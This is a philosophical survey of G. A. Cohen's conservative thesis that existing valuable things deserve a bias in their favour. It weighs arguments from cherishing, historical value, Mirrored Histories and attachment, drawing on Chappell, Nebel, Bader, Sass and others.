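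Particular and personal valuing are attitudes to a thing that someone finds good or dear. Accepting the given means restraining one's own will, and it can apply even where nothing is lost. Quigley mentions Cohen's example of a man who slowly replaces the "fleshly parts" of his body with artificial ones. If the man survives and functions better afterward, someone who values him as a particular person still has him, and so do his friends, but one may feel that he ought to have left more of himself alone.

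The given may also be unwelcome. At the beginning of the essay, Cohen recalls Jesus in the garden of Gethsemane, who asks God to spare him the suffering to come and then submits to God's will. Cohen says this is connected to his conservatism in a way "as yet to be mapped". The story shows that people can accept what they would never cherish, such as a crucifixion. The idea needs limits, though, since we do not think people should have accepted smallpox. Cohen says only that we should accept some things, without saying which.

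McPherson regards accepting the given as the basis of the other two ideas, because valuable things and personal attachments are both part of the world as we find it. Quigley also tries to unite the three ideas, arguing that the importance of accepting the given justifies our attachments. McPherson calls his own view "existential conservatism", meaning a general stance of looking for what is good in the world, being grateful for it and trying to conserve it. Nebel uses the same name for something narrower, Cohen's thesis about existing things of final value. A curator who thought life was on the whole a misfortune could accept that thesis and refuse to break up a statue, but would not be an existential conservative in McPherson's sense.

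On McPherson's reading, our spiritual requirements include gratitude, and with it the ability to see the world as worthwhile despite its evils. He also defends Cohen's remark about insanity. He argues that if we treat everything as material for our choices, nothing outside our own will can make one choice matter more than another, and we have no reason to want anything. He draws on the philosophers David Wiggins and Michael Sandel, both of whom Cohen cites. Sandel objects to the genetic engineering of children because he thinks parents should appreciate a child as a gift, not as a product of their will.

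McPherson's argument may work against someone who recognises no value outside their own will, but Cohen's main opponents do recognise such value. Someone who wants to maximize beauty believes that beauty matters regardless of what she wants, and she lets it guide her choices. She would break up a statue for the sake of a better one out of deference to beauty, so her attitude is not one of universal mastery.

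McPherson also changes Cohen's idea by speaking of appreciating the given, not merely accepting it. We can appreciate only what is good in some way, so the change brings the third idea closer to particular valuing and makes the three easier to unite. But appreciation fits the Gethsemane story less well, because Jesus there accepts something he would rather avoid. Gratitude for a thing also does not obviously rule out exchanging it, since a person can be thankful for a first flat and still move to a better one.

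The third idea exposes Cohen to an objection that the other two avoid. McPherson argues that Cohen's luck egalitarianism, his objection to unchosen inequalities, is itself a refusal to accept the given, and that justice should instead aim to ensure that everyone has enough. Elsewhere Cohen can reply that an injustice has no value worth conserving, but he can't do so here because accepting the given isn't limited to valuable things. His better reply is that an egalitarian can leave people's talents as they are and redistribute only the income they bring.

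## Does cherishing a thing commit us to keeping it?

Cohen's charge that someone treats a statue as a mere vessel when they happily exchange it for a slightly better one rests on an argument about cherishing. To cherish something is to hold it dear and look after it. The argument has four steps:

1. Anything that has intrinsic value is worth cherishing.
2. Nothing is worth cherishing if we have no reason to regret its destruction as such.
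3. People who care only about the value in things never have a reason to regret the destruction of a valuable thing as such.
4. Therefore we are right to have a bias in favour of existing bearers of value.

Suppose a fire destroys a fresco. You might regret this because the town is now uglier, or because the caretaker is in tears. But if you regret the destruction of the fresco "as such", you would still have something to regret if an equally lovely fresco replaced it and the caretaker cheered up.

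Somebody who cares only about beauty would be sorry about the fire, but her regret would end when the new fresco arrived. This is consistent with step 3, because she minds only the lack of a replacement. Step 3 is easier to accept as a claim about her outlook than as a claim about her. A man who cares only about money still has reason to regret hurting his sister, and a maximizer may also have reasons she doesn't recognise. Cohen argues that if only value mattered, nobody would have reason to regret the destruction of a valuable thing as such. So if steps 1 and 2 are true, value is not all that matters. Step 4 goes further, because it concerns what we should prefer as well as what we should regret.

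### The Tintoretto and the Picasso

In support of step 2, Cohen points out that when you buy a picture, you can sensibly say, "I shall value this until something better comes along," but you can't in the same way say, "I shall cherish this until something better comes along." The second remark might be a correct prediction of how long your feelings will last, but it can't express a decision to cherish the picture. Cohen concludes that if you happily replace a Tintoretto with a slightly better Picasso, you do not cherish the Tintoretto.

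Chappell (2008) quotes this passage in *Cohen-Conservatism revisited*, a blog post about a workshop where Cohen discussed the essay. A reader objected that the passage depended entirely on the word "happily", since people often give up things they cherish for something better, but reluctantly and with great regret. The reader also thought a familiar idea could explain the regret. If there are several kinds of value, and none can make up for the loss of another, then somebody who gives up truth for friendship should feel the loss even if the choice was right.

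Chappell replied that this idea can't explain the difference between giving something up and passing it up. If the regret came from the different kinds of value in the two pictures, the choice would be just as painful for a buyer who owned neither. But such a buyer could happily choose the Picasso. Similarly, it is normal to take a better-paid job over one that would bring more friends, but giving up an actual friend for money is very different.

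This answers the point about kinds of value but not the reader's first point, that a person can cherish the Tintoretto and still exchange it, as long as they are sorry to see it go. Cohen accepts this when the gain is large. When the gain is small, he needs cherishing to involve some unwillingness to cause the loss, as well as sorrow afterwards. Such unwillingness does seem to be part of what we ordinarily mean by cherishing. If a father sold his daughter's childhood drawings for five pounds, we would doubt that he had cherished them, however sorry he was afterwards.

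Bader points out a curious consequence of the contrast between passing up and giving up. Suppose the bias in favour of any existing picture is 5. You own a picture worth 100, and you can replace it with one worth 103 or one worth 107. Only the second gain is larger than the bias, so you should choose the picture worth 107. But suppose you choose the one worth 103 by mistake. It now exists, so the bias applies to it. Exchanging it for the better picture would gain only 4, so you should keep it, even though you were wrong to choose it. This is odd if the bias is an amount of value, but natural if the bias comes from cherishing. For example, a couple who adopted one cat when they should have adopted another can rightly refuse to swap.

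The example of the two pictures has a more serious flaw. Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, observes that Cohen often moves between substituting one object for another and destroying one object to create another. A collector who replaces his Tintoretto normally sells it, so the picture survives. If selling it shows that he didn't cherish it, then cherishing a picture involves wanting to keep it as one's own, which is personal valuing. But the argument is supposed to concern the destruction of valuable things, whoever owns them. A better example would be a forgotten Tintoretto that nobody alive has seen and that somebody must destroy to make a slightly better picture. Many people would still hesitate, but we could not explain their hesitation as reluctance to part with a possession.

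### Is every valuable thing worth cherishing?

Chappell thinks step 1 is the crucial step in the argument. He suggests that perhaps only things we love, or are otherwise attached to, call for cherishing. If so, step 1 is false of the Tintoretto in the attic, and the only bias left is personal valuing, which a utilitarian can accept. He also considers a more radical possibility, that nothing warrants cherishing before somebody cherishes it. Falling in love would then be a happy mistake, rather like a false belief that cheers you up. It would be good to be in love, though nothing about the beloved would justify it.

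Step 1 says only that every valuable thing deserves to be cherished, so that a person who does cherish one isn't making a mistake. It doesn't require anyone to cherish them all, which would be impossible because there are far too many. This makes the step easier to believe but weakens the conclusion. If cherishing the statue is optional, the bias that comes with cherishing it would seem to be optional too, and a curator who never cherished it could exchange it without doing anything wrong. But Cohen held the stronger view that somebody who happily makes the exchange mistreats the statue.

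Some cases from the workshop test step 1 directly. One participant pointed out that you can harmlessly replace a rosebush in your garden with another of similar beauty, while replacing the whole garden seems to involve more of a loss. A natural explanation is that the garden survives a change of rosebush, just as All Souls survives a change of cook, so someone who cherishes the garden needn't mind. But the old rosebush was beautiful too, and it has not survived. If everything with intrinsic value is worth cherishing, someone should have a reason to be sorry about the rosebush. Cohen tried to explain away the judgment that replacing it is harmless. Chappell took the participant's point to be that it might be better to accept the judgment and investigate the limits of Cohen's thesis. Matthes's stolen flowers also suggest that the thesis has limits.

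Another participant brought up valuable things too far away to ever affect us. If God told us he had replaced some of them with something better, we would probably feel no regret. This suggests that it isn't enough for a valuable thing to exist, and that we must also have some connection with it.

Chappell offered a case on the other side. An Antarctic lake, frozen over for millennia, is full of unknown organisms that we could make even more interesting by exposing them to radiation. Doing so seems repugnant, although nobody has ever had any connection with them. Perhaps we create a connection by interfering, since it seems less bad if God changes the organisms before we discover the lake. But the repugnance may instead arise because the organisms are alive, or because the plan to improve them resembles the attitude of universal mastery that Cohen discusses under accepting the given. A simpler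 test would be a sealed cave of beautiful crystals that we could dissolve and regrow in a slightly finer form. Reluctance to do this would be better evidence for step 1, though most people would probably feel less of it.

Cherishing may also be the wrong name for the attitude Cohen has in mind. Chappell imagines time-travellers who change the past so that a better thing came into existence in place of one we now cherish. He suspects that Cohen would not object, because nobody would be replacing an existing thing. As Chappell remembers the discussion, Cohen thought that only personal value, such as the value of one's own children, gives us reason to be especially glad that history turned out as it did. But people who cherish something are usually glad that it came into existence. If we can respond properly to a fine statue without minding whether anyone ever made it, the proper response is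 cooler than a parent's love, and we can't assume that it includes the same loyalty.

Much therefore depends on what "cherish" means. If it means admiring a thing and taking good care of it, step 1 is very plausible but step 2 looks false, because the curator who values only the beauty in her statue cherishes it in this sense and would have nothing to regret if an equally beautiful statue replaced it. If cherishing includes loyalty to the particular thing, step 2 is secure, but step 1 becomes the claim that every intrinsically valuable thing deserves such loyalty, which is close to what Cohen set out to prove. Someone who already finds that claim plausible can use the argument to see what follows from it, but a maximizer will reject step 1.

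### Vessels of value

Cohen's complaint about treating things as mere vessels for value might stand even if "cherishing" is too strong a word. Nebel defends the complaint with the philosopher Robert Nozick's principle that we should treat everything as having "the profile of value it has". This means responding to the kind of value a thing has as well as the amount. If a statue is valuable for its own sake, it is a mistake to care about it only as a means of keeping total value high.

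A maximizer may object that she doesn't treat the statue as a means. A jug is a means of holding water, which we can pour into another jug. But we can't transfer a statue's beauty to another statue, and the statue doesn't produce its beauty in the way that a jug stops water from spilling. She can say that she wants there to be beautiful statues for their own sake, and that this is one of them. Cohen seems to have seen the difficulty, since he says only that she treats the statue as having "(so to speak)" merely instrumental value. The statue is still like a jug in one respect, because on her view we can replace it without losing anything that matters.

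Nebel explains this with a comparison to mass. The British philosopher G. E. Moore thought of goodness as a single property that many different things can have. Replacing a three-gram object with another three-gram object loses no mass, and on Moore's view the same is true of goodness. Nebel finds this view deeply unattractive, above all as an account of people. Our reason for caring about our friends isn't that they contain a certain quantity of goodness. This is hard to deny, but we care about friends partly because their lives can go well or badly for them, and it is much less obvious that anything can go well or badly for a statue.

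If the complaint is sound, Cohen cannot meet it by giving existing things extra value. At the workshop, a participant noted that some feature of the existing thing, perhaps its existence or its history with us, must make it reasonable to prefer it to a better replacement. Some theories hold that a thing's having value just is our having reason to desire it, and on those theories this feature simply makes the existing thing more valuable. Chappell suggested defining value by impartial reasons only, so that we can have other reasons to prefer the lesser good. Bader goes further and argues that a container with added value is still a container. Someone who pays more for a jug because of its handsome handle will still exchange it for a jug that is worth more in total. This gives Bader a further reason to prefer the idea of a status we must respect. He also suggests that a thing's value might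 be inseparable from the thing.

### From caring about a thing to preserving it

Nebel agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things, not merely their value, but he denies that this gives us a reason to preserve them. If value itself were what we should care about, we would be justified in exchanging a thing for a slightly better one. This doesn't imply that the exchange would be unjustified if we should care about the thing itself. In the same way, a street is wet if it has been raining, but it may also be wet because somebody has washed it.

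Nebel illustrates this with a variation on the two $10 bills. Suppose you own a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, and you value it for its own sake because it was hers. You lose it in acquiring another of her dresses, which is equally valuable in the same way. Nebel does not think it obvious that you have more reason for regret than if the dresses had been merely useful. You can be content with the second dress even though you never thought of the first as a mere container of value.

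The example shows that accepting a substitute doesn't prove that someone cares only about value. It is a weaker test of Cohen's conclusion, because nobody in it destroys one valuable thing to create another. Nobody can now make a dress that belonged to Diana, so the second dress must have existed all along. If the first dress has passed to somebody else, both survive and there is no loss on Cohen's thesis, as with the museums that exchanged their Warhols. If the first dress has been burned, there is one fewer of Diana's dresses, which even a maximizer would regret.

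In an example of Samuel Scheffler's that Quigley reports, a painter named Jill wants to create new pictures. She is not trying to maximize the amount of art in the world and has no particular interest in preserving art. In Quigley's telling, she might even destroy one of her own pictures to make another she knows will be less valuable. Jill can hardly be treating her pictures as vessels of value, since she is willing to end up with less of it. She cares about particular works but has no bias in favour of those that already exist.

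A conservative may answer that Jill doesn't cherish the picture she destroys, and that she has a reason to spare it whether or not she notices. That may be so, because the example shows that her attitude is possible, not that it is right. But the answer relies on step 1 again. The distinction between a thing and its value does not by itself give Jill a reason to favour the picture on her wall over the one she is about to paint, because both are things, not merely amounts of value.

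Bader exposes the same gap by asking whether, if we should be biased in favour of existing good things, we should also be biased against existing bad ones. Suppose a town has a hideous statue worth −10, and the bias against it is 5, so that it counts for −15. Replacing it with a statue worth −12 would then look like an improvement. Once the new statue exists, it counts for −17, so a third worth −14 would look better still. A town that followed this rule could keep replacing its statue with a worse one and count each change as an improvement.

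The argument from cherishing has a parallel for bad things. Whatever is intrinsically bad is worth loathing, nothing is worth loathing unless we have reason to be glad of its destruction as such, and people who care only about amounts of badness never have that reason. It should follow that we are right to be biased against existing bad things, and so to accept something slightly worse to be rid of them. Hardly anyone would believe this. We can be glad that a hideous statue has been destroyed without having any reason to replace it with a worse one. So a reason to feel something about the destruction of a particular thing is not automatically a reason to prefer one outcome to another. Cohen could say that good and bad things differ in this respect, but the argument from cherishing does not explain why they should.

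Cherishing might still supply what is missing, because Jill can cherish the picture on her wall but not the next one, which does not yet exist. Scheffler (2017), in *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations*, a lecture from 2015, compares Cohen's conservatism with his own, which starts from this fact about attachment. Nebel instead appeals to what is good for the thing we preserve. Cohen's argument, however, is about what is worth cherishing, whether or not anyone cherishes it, and the next picture will be just as worth cherishing once Jill has painted it.

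Scheffler's example builds on one from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, which Cohen discusses in his essay. According to Quigley, Cohen saw that her point was serious but did not seem to see that it undermined the conservative part of his proposal. On the same page, Cohen remarks that if he reworked the essay, he would relax its emphasis on valuable things "that now exist". He could harmlessly include things that will exist whatever we do, as O'Brien's alternative formulation shows. But if he extended the bias to every picture that somebody might paint, the picture Jill has not yet begun would count as much as the one on her wall, and no bias would remain.

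## Can a theory that counts only value explain the same judgments?

A maximizer can object to modernising All Souls, or to breaking up a fine statue, without abandoning her theory. She can argue that Cohen failed to count all the value the old college or statue has, and that keeping it produces the most value once we do. If she can do this for every example, the examples give no special support to Cohen's thesis. O'Brien thinks she can do it for Cohen's own examples.

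### Many kinds of value

A reformed All Souls would produce more scholarship, but scholarship may not be the only good thing about the college. A self-governing society of scholars also offers independence from funders and unhurried fellowship. Someone who thinks these are good for their own sake can describe the reform as a gain in one kind of value and a loss in another. She can then regret the reform even if the gain is larger, or oppose it if the loss is larger, without appealing to loyalty to the college itself.

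A maximizer can use this explanation even though she has to put everything on one scale, because values can differ in kind and still be comparable in amount. As Matthes points out, a person who accepts money for an artwork need not think that money and art are valuable in the same way.

The explanation works only when some kind of value becomes scarcer. Suppose a benefactor offers to found a college in Cambridge with the same self-government, the same sort of fellowship and slightly better scholarship, on condition that All Souls closes. Every kind of value survives, and the total rises. Many people would still object, so they can't be objecting to the loss of a kind of value. But the new college could not copy All Souls' nearly six centuries of history.

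### Value that comes from history

Sass argues that a maximizer can treat history as a source of final value. The pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, an example Sass takes from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, may be worth keeping for its own sake even though other pens write just as well. The old customs of All Souls may have this kind of value too, and may also raise the Fellows' morale. If so, replacing them could lower total value, and the maximizer would agree with Cohen about what to do.

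The maximizer also has a rule for hard cases. She adds up the final and instrumental value of an old building, does the same for its replacement, and keeps the old building only if its total is greater. This rule seems to give sensible answers when the building is a fire trap, or when a constitution embodies a nation's ideals but leads to constant strife. Her explanation also fits the fact, awkward for Cohen, that people mind the destruction of the long-admired *David* much more than that of the newly finished *Eve*.

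She still has to say which histories add value, because everything has a history. Matthes, who discusses this problem, counts a thing as irreplaceable in a sense that matters if and only if no plausible substitute would be valuable in the same way. A distinctive past is not enough to make a thing irreplaceable in this sense. Han van Meegeren's forged Vermeers are authentic Van Meegerens, and their inauthenticity matters only if we are judging them as Vermeers.

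Matthes concludes that historical objects are special because they connect us with important parts of the past in a way that would otherwise be impossible. Such objects can still be replaceable. Two letters that a soldier wrote home from the same battle might give us much the same connection with it, so if an archive lost one, the other could serve in its place.

Matthes thinks Cohen's account assumes irreplaceability without explaining it. If every intrinsically valuable thing has a further value as the particular thing it is, then by definition nothing else can supply that value.

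Nebel and the philosopher Johann Frick read Cohen's "intrinsic" as "final". That reading lets his thesis cover antiquities, but it does not answer this charge. It also helps the maximizer, because if a Roman lamp's past can give it final value, she can include that value in her total and conclude that the lamp is worth more than its replacement.

### Preserving and creating

The obvious way to block her explanation is to stipulate that the old thing is not worth more. Sass imagines an old building that is valuable for its history and beauty, and a new one that would be equally valuable overall as convenient offices. It still seems fitting to regret demolishing the old building more than never putting up the new one. If we have more reason to keep the old building when the values are equal, it would be surprising if an extra thousandth of a unit of value in the new one gave us more reason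 to replace it.

The maximizer can reply that people don't follow the stipulation. When they picture the two buildings and feel that the old one should stay, they may be judging that it is more valuable, despite what they were told to assume. This is a fair worry about any thought experiment that assigns numbers to value, since nobody can see that a building is worth exactly 100.

Sass therefore looks for a pattern across several choices. We may have a stronger reason to preserve a thing that exists than to create the same thing if it didn't exist. Sass illustrates this with the following weights, where x is something like a historic building and y is its possible replacement.

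| | Reason to preserve it | Reason to create it |
|---|---|---|
| x | 98 | 90 |
| y | 95 | 95 |

If neither exists and we can create only one, we should create y, because 95 is more than 90. If x already exists and we would have to destroy it to create y, we should keep x, because 98 is more than 95.

Whether this supports Cohen depends on how a thing's value is related to these reasons. If value corresponds to the reason to create, x is worth 90 and y is worth 95. If it corresponds to the average of the two reasons, x is worth 94 and y is still worth 95. Either way, we should keep the less valuable thing, as Cohen claims. But if value corresponds only to the reason to preserve, x is more valuable and the maximizer is right. Sass finds this last option unintuitive, partly because consequentialists have usually been concerned with what to bring about. But what consequentialists usually discuss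 is weak evidence about how value itself works.

To make the pattern plausible, Sass describes a town that could replace its cathedral with a theme park. The park would bring in money and give children something to do besides play video games, but it still seems the town should keep the cathedral. Now suppose the town has no cathedral and must choose between building one and building a theme park. The new cathedral would eventually become as historically significant as the old one in the first case. Planning rules would delay the park's opening until then, so the town would not get the park's benefits any earlier. Even so, it can seem reasonable to build the park.

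The matching delays rule out impatience as an explanation for the difference, but they don't remove our doubts about the future. We know that people care about the existing cathedral, and it is hard to believe a guarantee that people will care as much about a building nobody has designed yet.

If the maximizer accepts the difference between the two choices, she can say that existence adds value. Sass attributes this reply to Brennan and Hamlin's *Conservative Value* (2016). It would explain why an existing cathedral counts for more than a possible one with the same qualities. Sass objects that philosophers don't usually regard existence as a property, so it is unclear how it could be a source of value. The reply also doesn't explain why existence would add value to cathedrals when it seems to add none to cinemas or pleasant sensations.

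Sass prefers an explanation based on what Stephen Darwall calls "recognition respect", which means giving something its due weight when we decide what to do. A town that tears down a war memorial to build a theme park fails to respect its heritage and the people who died, but a town that builds the park instead of a new memorial need not disrespect anyone. This kind of respect is hard to fit into a theory on which we should produce as much value as possible, because we don't show more respect for a heritage by producing more things that will one day be historic. But the explanation applies only to historically significant things, so it doesn't explain Cohen's judgment about the five-minute-old picture.

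### Counting each thing separately

Another defence of the maximizer concerns how she values things, not how much value they have. Chappell's *Value Receptacles* (2015) responds to the complaint that utilitarians treat people as containers of happiness. In the philosopher Peter Singer's earlier version of the complaint, utilitarians think it doesn't matter if a container breaks, as long as we can pour its contents into another without spilling any.

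Chappell imagines Connie the Consequentialist, who has enough anti-venom to save only one of two people who have swallowed poison. Total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees with the critics that Connie is making a serious moral mistake, but he thinks a utilitarian can avoid it.

Chappell thinks the problem is that Connie treats the two people as fungible, or freely interchangeable, and he calls fungibility "the mark of the instrumental". Connie values each person's welfare only as a means to total welfare, much as we value a banknote only for what it will buy. Each person's welfare contributes to total welfare by being part of it, rather than by causing it as a job causes income. Chappell's example of this kind of means is a foot massage. He does not care which foot is massaged, as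 long as they feel equally good, which suggests that he wants pleasure of that kind in general and values the pleasure in each foot only as a contribution to it.

Chappell calls Connie's view token-monistic utilitarianism, because it gives final value to a single thing, the total. On his alternative, token-pluralistic utilitarianism, each person's welfare is a separate final value. Someone who responds correctly to these values will want each person's welfare for its own sake, as strongly as the amount of value at stake warrants. She will be torn between the two poison victims, where Connie was indifferent, because she has two equally strong desires that conflict. If she can help one person a great deal by harming another slightly, she should do it, but the harm is still regrettable for the sake of the person who suffers it. By contrast, someone who invests $5 and gets back $10 has nothing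 to regret.

Seth Lazar thinks that the view Chappell rejects is a straw man. In an objection quoted in Chappell's *Constitutive Instrumentality* (2018), Lazar argues that total well-being just is everybody's well-being taken together, so anyone who values the total for its own sake already values each person's share for its own sake. But the foot massage example suggests that we can value a whole for its own sake without valuing each of its parts that way, since we can want pleasure for its own sake without caring separately about the pleasure in each foot.

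Chappell's argument extends to works of art, if each work has final value. He says that choosing between a great painting and an equally great sculpture is quite different from choosing between two ways of saving the same painting. A token-pluralist can therefore regret the destruction of the *David* as such, even if Michelangelo makes the *Eve* out of it. This is a problem for Cohen's argument from cherishing, because he assumes that people who care only about value never have a reason for such regret. The assumption is true of someone like Connie, but not of a maximizer who values each statue separately.

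Such a maximizer values particular things, so Cohen could welcome her as a convert. Chappell cites Cohen's essay to support the idea that a correct moral theory must value particular individuals and not only the general welfare. But the maximizer would still destroy the *David* in exchange for the *Eve*, with regret, because her desire for the *David* has a strength of 100 and her desire for the *Eve* has a strength of 101.

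Chappell's objection to killing a person and replacing them with somebody slightly happier is that death usually thwarts a person's plans and projects, which may be bad enough to outweigh the small gain in happiness. Statues have no plans, so this objection doesn't apply to the *David*. Chappell leaves open the general question of whether to benefit people who exist or create happier ones. He says that respect for separate persons does not require us to favour existing people, but that there may be other reasons to do so, in which case utilitarians could change their theory of value to match.

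He also allows some regret about what never exists. If Bill and Max are both childless, and only one of them can have a happy child, we can want each to have one. We can want this for the sake of the world, though not for the sake of a child who will never exist, and we can regret that Max's child never existed. So a token-pluralist may feel differently about losing the *David* than about never getting the *Eve*, but this doesn't give the *David* any extra weight.

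### Mirrored Histories

In all these cases, the existing thing and its replacement are distinct, so a maximizer can look for a difference in their value. O'Brien's case, Mirrored Histories, prevents this by putting the same object on both sides of the comparison.

Suppose the object is a beautiful crystal. In one possible history of the universe, it comes into existence at a moment t and then exists forever. In the other, it has always existed, but at t it ceases to exist and never returns. The histories are otherwise equally good, and as far as the crystal's existence is concerned, each is like the other run backwards.

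Since it is the same crystal, it is equally beautiful in both histories and has the same kinds of value. It also exists for equally long, because each day it exists after t in one history matches a day before t in the other. So we have no reason to think that either history contains more of the crystal's value. But only one of them contains a loss. If that history gives us something to regret that the other does not, the amount of value can't explain why.

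Cohen's thesis does explain it. In the history with the loss, the crystal exists before t, and its existence is a reason to conserve it, yet it does not survive. In the other history, no crystal exists before t, so there is no reason of this kind to produce one, and once one exists, it lasts for ever.

The case needs an endless future because an ordinary object would be lost in both histories. If the crystal lasted a thousand years before t in one history and a thousand years after t in the other, it would just perish at different times.

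None of the earlier explanations fits the case. No kind of value becomes scarcer overall in one history than in the other. If age adds value, the wrong history comes out better, because a crystal that has always existed is older on any day than the other crystal will ever be. Chappell's utilitarian has a separate desire for this crystal to exist, but both histories seem to satisfy that desire equally.

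Treating the bias as extra value doesn't help either. In Bader's reconstruction of Cohen's view, a thing gets extra value if it exists independently of our choices, whether in the past, present or future. The crystal exists at some time in both histories, so it gets the same extra value in both. The same is true if existence adds value, as Brennan and Hamlin suggest, because the crystal has the added value on every day it exists, and it exists for the same number of days in both histories. They could break the tie by adding that losing an existing thing is bad beyond the value missing afterwards, but that is a claim about loss, not existence.

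Bader's own suggestion, that existing things have a status we should respect, does better. If somebody smashes the crystal at t, they fail to respect it, and nobody does anything comparable in the other history. But if the crystal crumbles by itself in an empty universe, nobody fails to respect anything, so the suggestion explains our regret only if respecting a thing includes being sorry that it is gone.

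### Is it only a bias towards the future?

O'Brien considers other explanations of the difference between the two histories. People generally prefer good things to lie ahead of them and bad things to be over. Someone who imagines standing at t has the crystal's whole existence ahead of her in one history and only its absence in the other. She may prefer the history without the loss for this reason alone.

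We can try to avoid a bias towards the future by imagining that we read a complete chronicle of each history from outside both, so that no part of either is past or future for us. If the destruction of the crystal still seems regrettable, that bias does not explain why. But it is difficult to be sure that we have really adopted this point of view. Imagining that we stand at some other moment within the histories doesn't help, because at every moment the crystal has more of its existence still to come in the history without the loss. A million years before t, the crystal has a million years left in one history and an endless future in the other.

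We may also prefer one history because we like improvement for its own sake, since one history improves while the other declines. We could remove this difference by comparing a history in which the crystal always exists with one in which an equally beautiful crystal replaces it at t. The level of value is then constant in both, but only the second contains a loss. However, this comparison again involves two different objects, which Mirrored Histories was meant to avoid, and a maximizer can say that a single everlasting crystal has special value. Each version of the case rules out some explanations and allows others, though it would be a strange coincidence if our judgment had a different explanation each time.

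### The mere destruction view

The maximizer can reply more directly that the destruction of a valuable thing is itself a bad event. On this mere destruction view, we should count that event along with the value of everything that exists. The two histories contain the same amount of the crystal's value, but one also contains its destruction, so that history is worse. The view gives the right verdict without any special reason to conserve what exists, and it could also explain why we shouldn't replace the *David*. If destroying the *David* is bad by 5 units, an *Eve* worth 101 doesn't make up for it.

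One difficulty is explaining why destruction is bad. Destroying a dull pebble does not seem bad at all, so the badness must have something to do with the value of what is destroyed. It can't just be that there is less value afterwards, because in Mirrored Histories the absence of value before t in the other history balances that loss. The natural explanation is that valuable things are worth conserving once they exist, which is Cohen's thesis.

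The view also has odd implications for short-lived things. Suppose a snow sculpture is worth 3 units and its melting is bad by 5 units. It would then have been better if nobody had made the sculpture, and we would have a reason not to make anything beautiful that won't last. The maximizer could avoid this by making the badness of destruction smaller than the value of the thing, or by exempting things that are meant to disappear, although she would have to justify the exemption. Cohen's thesis doesn't directly have this implication, because a reason to conserve the sculpture once it exists is not a reason against making it. Still, it might be unwise to make things that we will have reason to conserve but can't, just as it is unwise to make promises we can't keep.

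How far the two views differ also depends on what counts as destruction. If destruction has to be something a person does, the view does not cover a crystal that crumbles by itself, whereas Cohen's thesis also covers neglect. If every way of ceasing to exist counts, the two views will agree about most cases and differ mainly over whether the badness of the loss or the reason to prevent it comes first.

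Mirrored Histories is therefore strong evidence against theories on which only the amount and kinds of value matter. It is weaker evidence against maximizing, because a maximizer can count loss as bad and still choose the best outcome. We also can't use it to judge how much a loss matters compared with a gain, since neither history offers anything better in exchange for the crystal. And some people will reasonably distrust their intuitions about eternal crystals.

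### Losing one to save five

Cohen need not object to every kind of maximizing. Suppose a burst pipe is flooding a museum's storeroom, and a curator can hold back the water only by jamming a carved oak panel into the doorway. This will ruin the panel but save five others just as fine. If each panel is worth 100 and the bias in favour of each is 5, she loses 105 and saves 525. All six panels already exist, so the bias gives her no reason to let five perish to save one.

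Most people think a surgeon must not kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, because he has a right that the others' need does not override. The oak panel has no such protection under Cohen's thesis. According to Bader, Cohen drew on comments by Hurka to distinguish his bias from a rule against destroying things, and thought the bias could help us decide which of several existing things to preserve. Someone who accepts the thesis could therefore aim to keep as much as possible of what is valuable and already exists, and accept the ruin of the panel as necessary to do so.

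Cohen wanted his view to be compatible with consequentialism, and whether it is depends on what consequentialism requires. Cohen's conservative can always choose the outcome she ranks highest, but her ranking changes as things come into existence. While only the *David* exists, she ranks keeping it above having a slightly better *Eve*. If somebody makes the exchange anyway, she will refuse to destroy the *Eve* to get back an equally good *David*. Most consequentialists want a single ranking of outcomes that doesn't change over time. A changing ranking can also create other problems, including one about transitivity that the philosopher John Broome has raised.

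The flooded storeroom case also limits what Bader can mean by a status that we should respect. If the status were like a person's right not to be used as a mere means, the curator would wrong the panel by using it as a plug, which is hard to believe. But she may owe it to the panel to be reluctant and to look for a sandbag first.

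## What else could justify a bias towards existing things?

Suppose a girl has drawn a whale in chalk on the pavement, rain is coming, and you have varnish that would preserve the drawing for decades. If the drawing has final value, Cohen's thesis gives you a reason to varnish it, but most people would think you had missed the point of chalk drawings. Nebel holds that we would have no reason to preserve such a drawing indefinitely, even if doing so did not change its value.

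Back rubs raise a similar difficulty, since nobody has reason to keep one pleasant sensation when another would feel slightly better. Cohen can exempt sensations by saying that we may want the best ones we can get, but that doesn't explain why they differ from statues.

Cohen's thesis is most awkward when something valuable has just gone. Because it protects what exists now, it favours a ruined All Souls over the college that reformers could still restore, and the medieval fake of Aristotle's *Poetics* over the lost original. (The original has to be really gone. If a copy survives inside some monastery wall, the book still exists and the thesis covers it.)

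A better account would explain why we should preserve valuable things, which the argument from cherishing also failed to do. Philosophers who have tried to explain this disagree about whether the reason comes from the thing itself or from the people who care about it.

### Attachment

You can believe that something is valuable without valuing it yourself. For example, you might think that opera is a great art form but have no interest in hearing any. Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, defends a conservatism based on our valuing things, and not only on their being valuable. If you value a rug that has been in your family for generations, its loss would distress you, and you see reasons to look after it that you don't have for other antique rugs, however fine. Valuing is therefore a kind of attachment. Attachment requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with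 something that has never existed, just as you can't yet be attached to the friends you will make in ten years.

Attachment can produce a bias towards existing things. Suppose an artist offers to paint over a picture you love and make a better one, which you would come to love just as much. You are now attached only to the old picture, so only that picture gives you reasons of attachment. On the view Nebel calls attitudinal conservatism, if we value something worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it. The view also fits the case of Jill, who would destroy one of her own pictures to paint another. She has no special reason to spare the old picture while she isn't attached to it, but she gains one if she grows fond of it.

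Nebel grants that the view accounts well for the whale and the back rub. People who value a chalk drawing value it partly because it won't last, so they can be sorry about the rain without having a reason to stop it. And we want pleasant sensations without being attached to any particular one, so nobody minds exchanging one pleasant moment for a better one. But we may be attached to kinds of pleasure. Suppose people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure but became so much better at enjoying intellectual pleasure that they felt better overall. Nebel thinks we would have reason to regret this loss as such.

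The main objection is that the view covers too little. Nebel doesn't value opera, Christianity, Slavic literature or your children, but accepts there is reason not to let any of them perish, even to make way for things Nebel does value. A defender can answer that other people value these things and that losing them would harm those people. Quigley finds this answer convincing and is puzzled that Nebel still lists the problem as unsolved.

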